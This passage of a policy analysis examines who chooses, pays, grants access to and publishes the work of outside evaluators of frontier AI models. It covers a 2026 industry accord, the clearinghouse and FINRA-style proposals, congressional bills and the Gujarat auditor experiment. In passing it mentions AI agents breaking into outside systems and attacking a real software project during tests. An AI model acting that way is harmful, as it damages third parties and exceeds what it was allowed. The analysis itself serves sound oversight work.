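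- **Who chooses the evaluator?** A developer with a free choice can pick a lenient one.
- **Who pays?** An evaluator that needs the developer's next contract has a reason to go easy on it.
- **Who controls access?** Whoever selects the records, the model version and the time allowed can keep an evaluator away from the problem.
- **Who decides what to publish?** A critical report does little for the public if the developer or an agency can bury it.

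METR's investigation at OpenAI did fairly well on payment, since METR took no fee, but OpenAI largely controlled the other three.

### What the companies promised in September

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent board committee should receive all the findings and make sure the company fixes the problems.

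The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The signatories did not define who may act as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm to test safeguards that the firm had helped design, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who can do them, but she is right that these definitions are missing. Each company can currently choose its assessor, pay it, set the terms of access and decide whether the public sees the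 report.

In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI were also expanding their work with outside evaluators, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary system for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex ones. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed such steps but said they relied on the companies' goodwill. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about the state of the science of evaluation and the field's independence. Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would lead to meaningful oversight.

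Brookings argues that access to a model is not enough to verify a developer's claims about it. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator a week of access to check its claim that a model won't help anyone make a weapon. She could read hundreds of conversations in which the model refuses and still not know whether anyone had tried hard to get past the refusals. To test the claim, she would need to choose her own sample of records, run new attempts on the version that customers use, and know what result would disprove the claim. METR and Redwood Research ran into this problem at OpenAI, which selected the first transcripts they received.

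### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

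The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR took place, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee could share something with an evaluator in good faith and still break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI needs such rules because details of an unreleased model could help a competitor or a hacker.

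Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make outside evaluation harder. Evaluators often learn what to ask for from people who work on a system, such as a researcher who mentions that an earlier version of a test gave a much worse result. Employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, and evaluators won't know what they have missed.

An access agreement could reduce this risk by listing the subjects that staff may discuss with evaluators and protecting anyone who keeps to them. It could also let staff speak to an evaluator without a manager present. A promise written by the company would be weaker than a legal protection, since the company could dispute whether its promise applied.

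### The clearinghouse proposal

The most developed plan for separating evaluators from developers is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, published on 28 September, the day before the accord. It begins by objecting that AI safety claims depend on tests by the developers or by assessors they select. Carmakers, toy manufacturers and drug companies cannot certify their own products in this way.

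The authors want a federal Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, which would sit between developers and private auditing firms. It would have four functions:

- **Oversight:** the government would directly supervise the firms that audit AI.
- **Accreditation:** a firm would have to meet minimum standards before it could take part.
- **Funding:** developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system, and the money would help new auditing firms enter the market.
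- **Assignment:** the clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary, would decide which auditor examined which developer.

A developer that has opted in and is about to finish a new model pays its fee to the clearinghouse, which assigns the audit to an accredited firm with no recent ties to the developer. If the firm reports that the model's safeguards are easy to defeat, the developer may be angry, but it can't choose a more agreeable firm for its next audit. The firm's future work depends on keeping its accreditation.

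Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer supervised private auditors to direct testing by an agency, partly because of two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect these cases to make neutral technical oversight by agencies much weaker. But their clearinghouse would be a federal body, so a president might be able to replace its leaders too. Spreading the audits among many private firms would limit the damage, although whoever controlled accreditation could still pressure all of them.

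The fees are a second weakness, because the developer with the most to hide can stay out if participation is voluntary. The government could use its buying power to change that. For example, GSA or the Pentagon could refuse to buy a model that had not gone through the clearinghouse.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes a similar idea, but with the money held outside government in a pooled fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would set criteria for assessors, such as strong security and a record of attacking systems to find their faults. A nonprofit would be more independent of the White House than a federal clearinghouse, but it could not compel anyone to contribute or to give assessors access to their systems.

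### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

There is good evidence from environmental auditing that changing how auditors are chosen and paid changes what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required highly polluting factories to have an annual audit by an outside firm, which each factory chose and paid directly.

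The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules and left the rest under the old system. Under the new rules, the regulator's partners assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

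Under the old system, many auditors simply reported that factories met the limits. They reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while the researchers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Firms that audited factories under both the old and new rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions.

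The result supports the clearinghouse's central idea, since random assignment and a common pool are close to what the Federation of American Scientists wants. METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging future invitations, a milder form of the pressure Gujarat's auditors faced. However, there are several reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assignment and pooled payment would achieve without the repeat measurements and bonuses. A clearinghouse that adopted only assignment and pooled payment might get much less than half the benefit. It could add repeat measurements fairly cheaply by keeping the tested version of a model and having a second team rerun a random sample of the tests.

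Dust is also easier to audit than an AI model, because an inspector can compare a reading with a legal limit and another inspector can repeat the reading the next week. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it remains very difficult to build a test that reliably measures what it is supposed to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The auditors in Gujarat mostly knew how to get the right answer and had a reason not to, whereas an honest AI evaluator could still be wrong because of a poor test.

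The number of companies being audited also matters. With hundreds of factories, no single one could do much harm to an auditor it disliked. A clearinghouse for AI audits might have fewer than ten major developers, and the pool could lose a large part of its income if one withdrew. Random assignment also requires a supply of roughly interchangeable auditors, which the AI field does not yet have.

The factories could not opt out, and a regulator could penalise them after an honest report of excess pollution, which is presumably why they reduced their pollution. The clearinghouse could produce equally honest reports about AI models, but developers would have less reason to act on them unless a customer, an insurer or an agency used the results.

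### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a new testing programme at the Department of Energy, which already runs laboratories for nuclear weapons research. They would have to hand over code, training data or model weights if the department asked. A company that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

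In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing AI agents that had broken into outside systems. They wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and House speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the election.

Two other bills deal with the testing centre itself. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on 26 February 2026. Its stated purposes are to establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools, support research and help companies of all sizes compete. It follows a 2024 bill of the same name that would have written the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, into law.

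In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It has sections on the centre, transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection, which would be relevant to employees who talk to evaluators. The draft would require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

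In exchange, the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September the two representatives were promoting a bill called the Frontier Act.

A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish or rename. Officials could still suppress the centre's reports unless Congress also required publication, as it did for the Pentagon's operational test office. Despite that requirement, the office's unclassified reports disappeared from the Pentagon's website.

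Senate negotiators considered a draft bill that would go further by giving AI companies a duty of care, letting the government block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But the Senate's bipartisan safety talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

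On 29 September Cruz also blocked Democrat Mark Warner's attempt to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act without a recorded vote. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### An industry body like FINRA

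Some supporters of self-regulation want developers to fund a permanent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that polices American stockbrokers. More than 3,000 firms fund FINRA through fees, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules after inviting public comment.

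An AI version could hire testers at industry salaries and keep them between projects, which would help with the shortage of skilled people. The signatories of the September accord have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A White House official told Curi that the leading companies should agree on what they want, because they "haven't agreed on anything".

The accord lacks the compulsory membership, penalties and government supervisor that give FINRA its power, and Congress would have to supply all three. Congress also could not hand all authority to the industry. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

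Dependence on funders would be a bigger problem for an AI equivalent of FINRA than for FINRA. If six companies paid for the body, each might provide about a sixth of its budget, and a threat to cut funding would be hard to ignore. Compulsory fees set by a formula would reduce this pressure. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover FINRA because FINRA is a private organisation, so Congress would need to write disclosure rules for the AI body.

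### Amodei's outline

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

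Placing evaluators inside companies would address a weakness in most of the other proposals, which is that a test shortly before release can come too late to catch problems in a developer's own use of the model. An evaluator inside the company could see how it was using the model and notice when plans changed. She might come to depend on the goodwill of the people around her, as bank examiners sometimes do, but rotating evaluators every year or two would reduce that risk.

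Under the accord, a bad evaluation result has no consequences. The power to block training would change that, but it would also make the choice of evaluator far more contentious, because one report could set a company back by months.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Anthropic can afford compliance costs that might bankrupt a start-up. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and would raise less suspicion if they applied only to developers with the most capable models.

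| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September accord | The company | The company | The company | The company, after its board committee has the findings |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Developers, since they can stay out | Depends on the clearinghouse's rules |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | The government | The government, by law | The government, which can classify results |
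| FINRA-style body | The body's own managers | Its members | The body, if membership is compulsory | The body and its federal supervisor |

None of these proposals clearly gives the evaluator the right to publish. One solution would be for the evaluator to release a summary on a fixed date. The developer could ask the evaluator to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, and a third party who had read the full report would settle any disagreement.

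### Too few testers, leaks and delay

A shortage of evaluators may limit every proposal. *Ecosystem requirements*, part of a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA that drew on public comments, describes a "substantial gap" between the demand for evaluators and the number available. Stein (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. The testing centre could not pay for that many on its current budget.

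Stein proposes that public bodies handle the tests most important to safety, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, while supervised private firms check companies' governance and security. This division seems sensible for hacking and weapons, where the government knows things that private testers don't, but it would leave the most sensitive results with the officials who have been least willing to publish.

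The best evaluators also tend to know the people they evaluate. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. Companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to the job. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave no competent evaluators, so requiring disclosure and a waiting period after leaving a company would be more practical.

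Each additional evaluator could leak a model's details or have them stolen by a hacker. Developers could reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company premises and keep no copies, which is partly how METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI. Accreditation could require good security. Tests can also cause harm, as when the British institute's agents attacked a real software project, so an accreditor would need to check how firms contain the models they test.

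A company that releases a new model every few months may reasonably worry that audits would cause delays. A clearinghouse could assign an auditor to a developer for a year at a time, so that the auditor already knew the company's systems when a model was ready. It could also separate quick checks before release from slower investigations afterwards. The narrow scope of METR's investigation at OpenAI showed that quick checks alone would not be enough.

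NTIA's *Independent evaluations* notes that auditors who could be liable for false assurances need agreed criteria to audit against. Without such criteria, a careful firm may refuse the work or hedge every finding so heavily that the report is useless.

### Capture by industry and by government

Industry can influence evaluators after the government has chosen them. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that the testing centre had picked Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf. In June 2025 Meta, a developer of frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. An accreditor would therefore need to review firms' ownership regularly and be able to withdraw approval quickly.

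Companies can also benefit from an audit that finds nothing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A developer facing a lawsuit might cite its certificate even if the auditor never examined the harm in question. That would be harder if each report stated what the assessor left out, as Desai suggests.

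Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals have the skills to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate what they find. Few companies would let a competitor examine an unreleased model.

The government could misuse its control of testing. White House officials have already removed a director of the testing centre, told the centre to pause its reports and kept the review framework secret. An administration could use a compulsory testing law to delay a company it disliked, which developers might fear given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. It could also pass a favoured company's model with little testing. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours limited government, objects that secret testing fails in its basic purpose of building public trust, and that the process risks becoming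 as prescriptive as licensing.

Reducing the risk of capture by the White House can increase the risk of capture by industry, and vice versa. A nonprofit evaluator funded by industry is safer from the White House but closer to the companies. An agency with compulsory powers is more independent of the companies but more exposed to the White House. The clearinghouse is meant to balance these risks by having the government supervise private firms paid by industry. Letting several evaluators examine the same model and publish separately would be safer still, because an official or developer would then have to silence all of them.

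### Whether the public would have a say

Most of these proposals would bring in more experts without consulting anyone else about what those experts should look for. The accord has no role for the public. Amodei's inside evaluators and the Energy Department's testers would be specialists, though Congress could question the department about its testers.

The pooled fund described by Tech Policy Press is more open, because it would take advice from organised civil society groups, though not from the general public. A FINRA-style body could also be open if its federal supervisor had to seek comments on proposed rules, as the SEC does. The public would have a say in the clearinghouse's accreditation standards if it issued them through notice and comment.

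Experts are the right people to design a test for hacking ability, but some related decisions are not technical, such as which harms to test for, how much risk to accept and how much to tell the public. For example, an evaluator can measure how often a model wrongly links someone to a terrorist group, but she can't determine from expertise alone how many such mistakes the government should tolerate. People the model might flag have as good a claim to be heard on that question as the company selling it.
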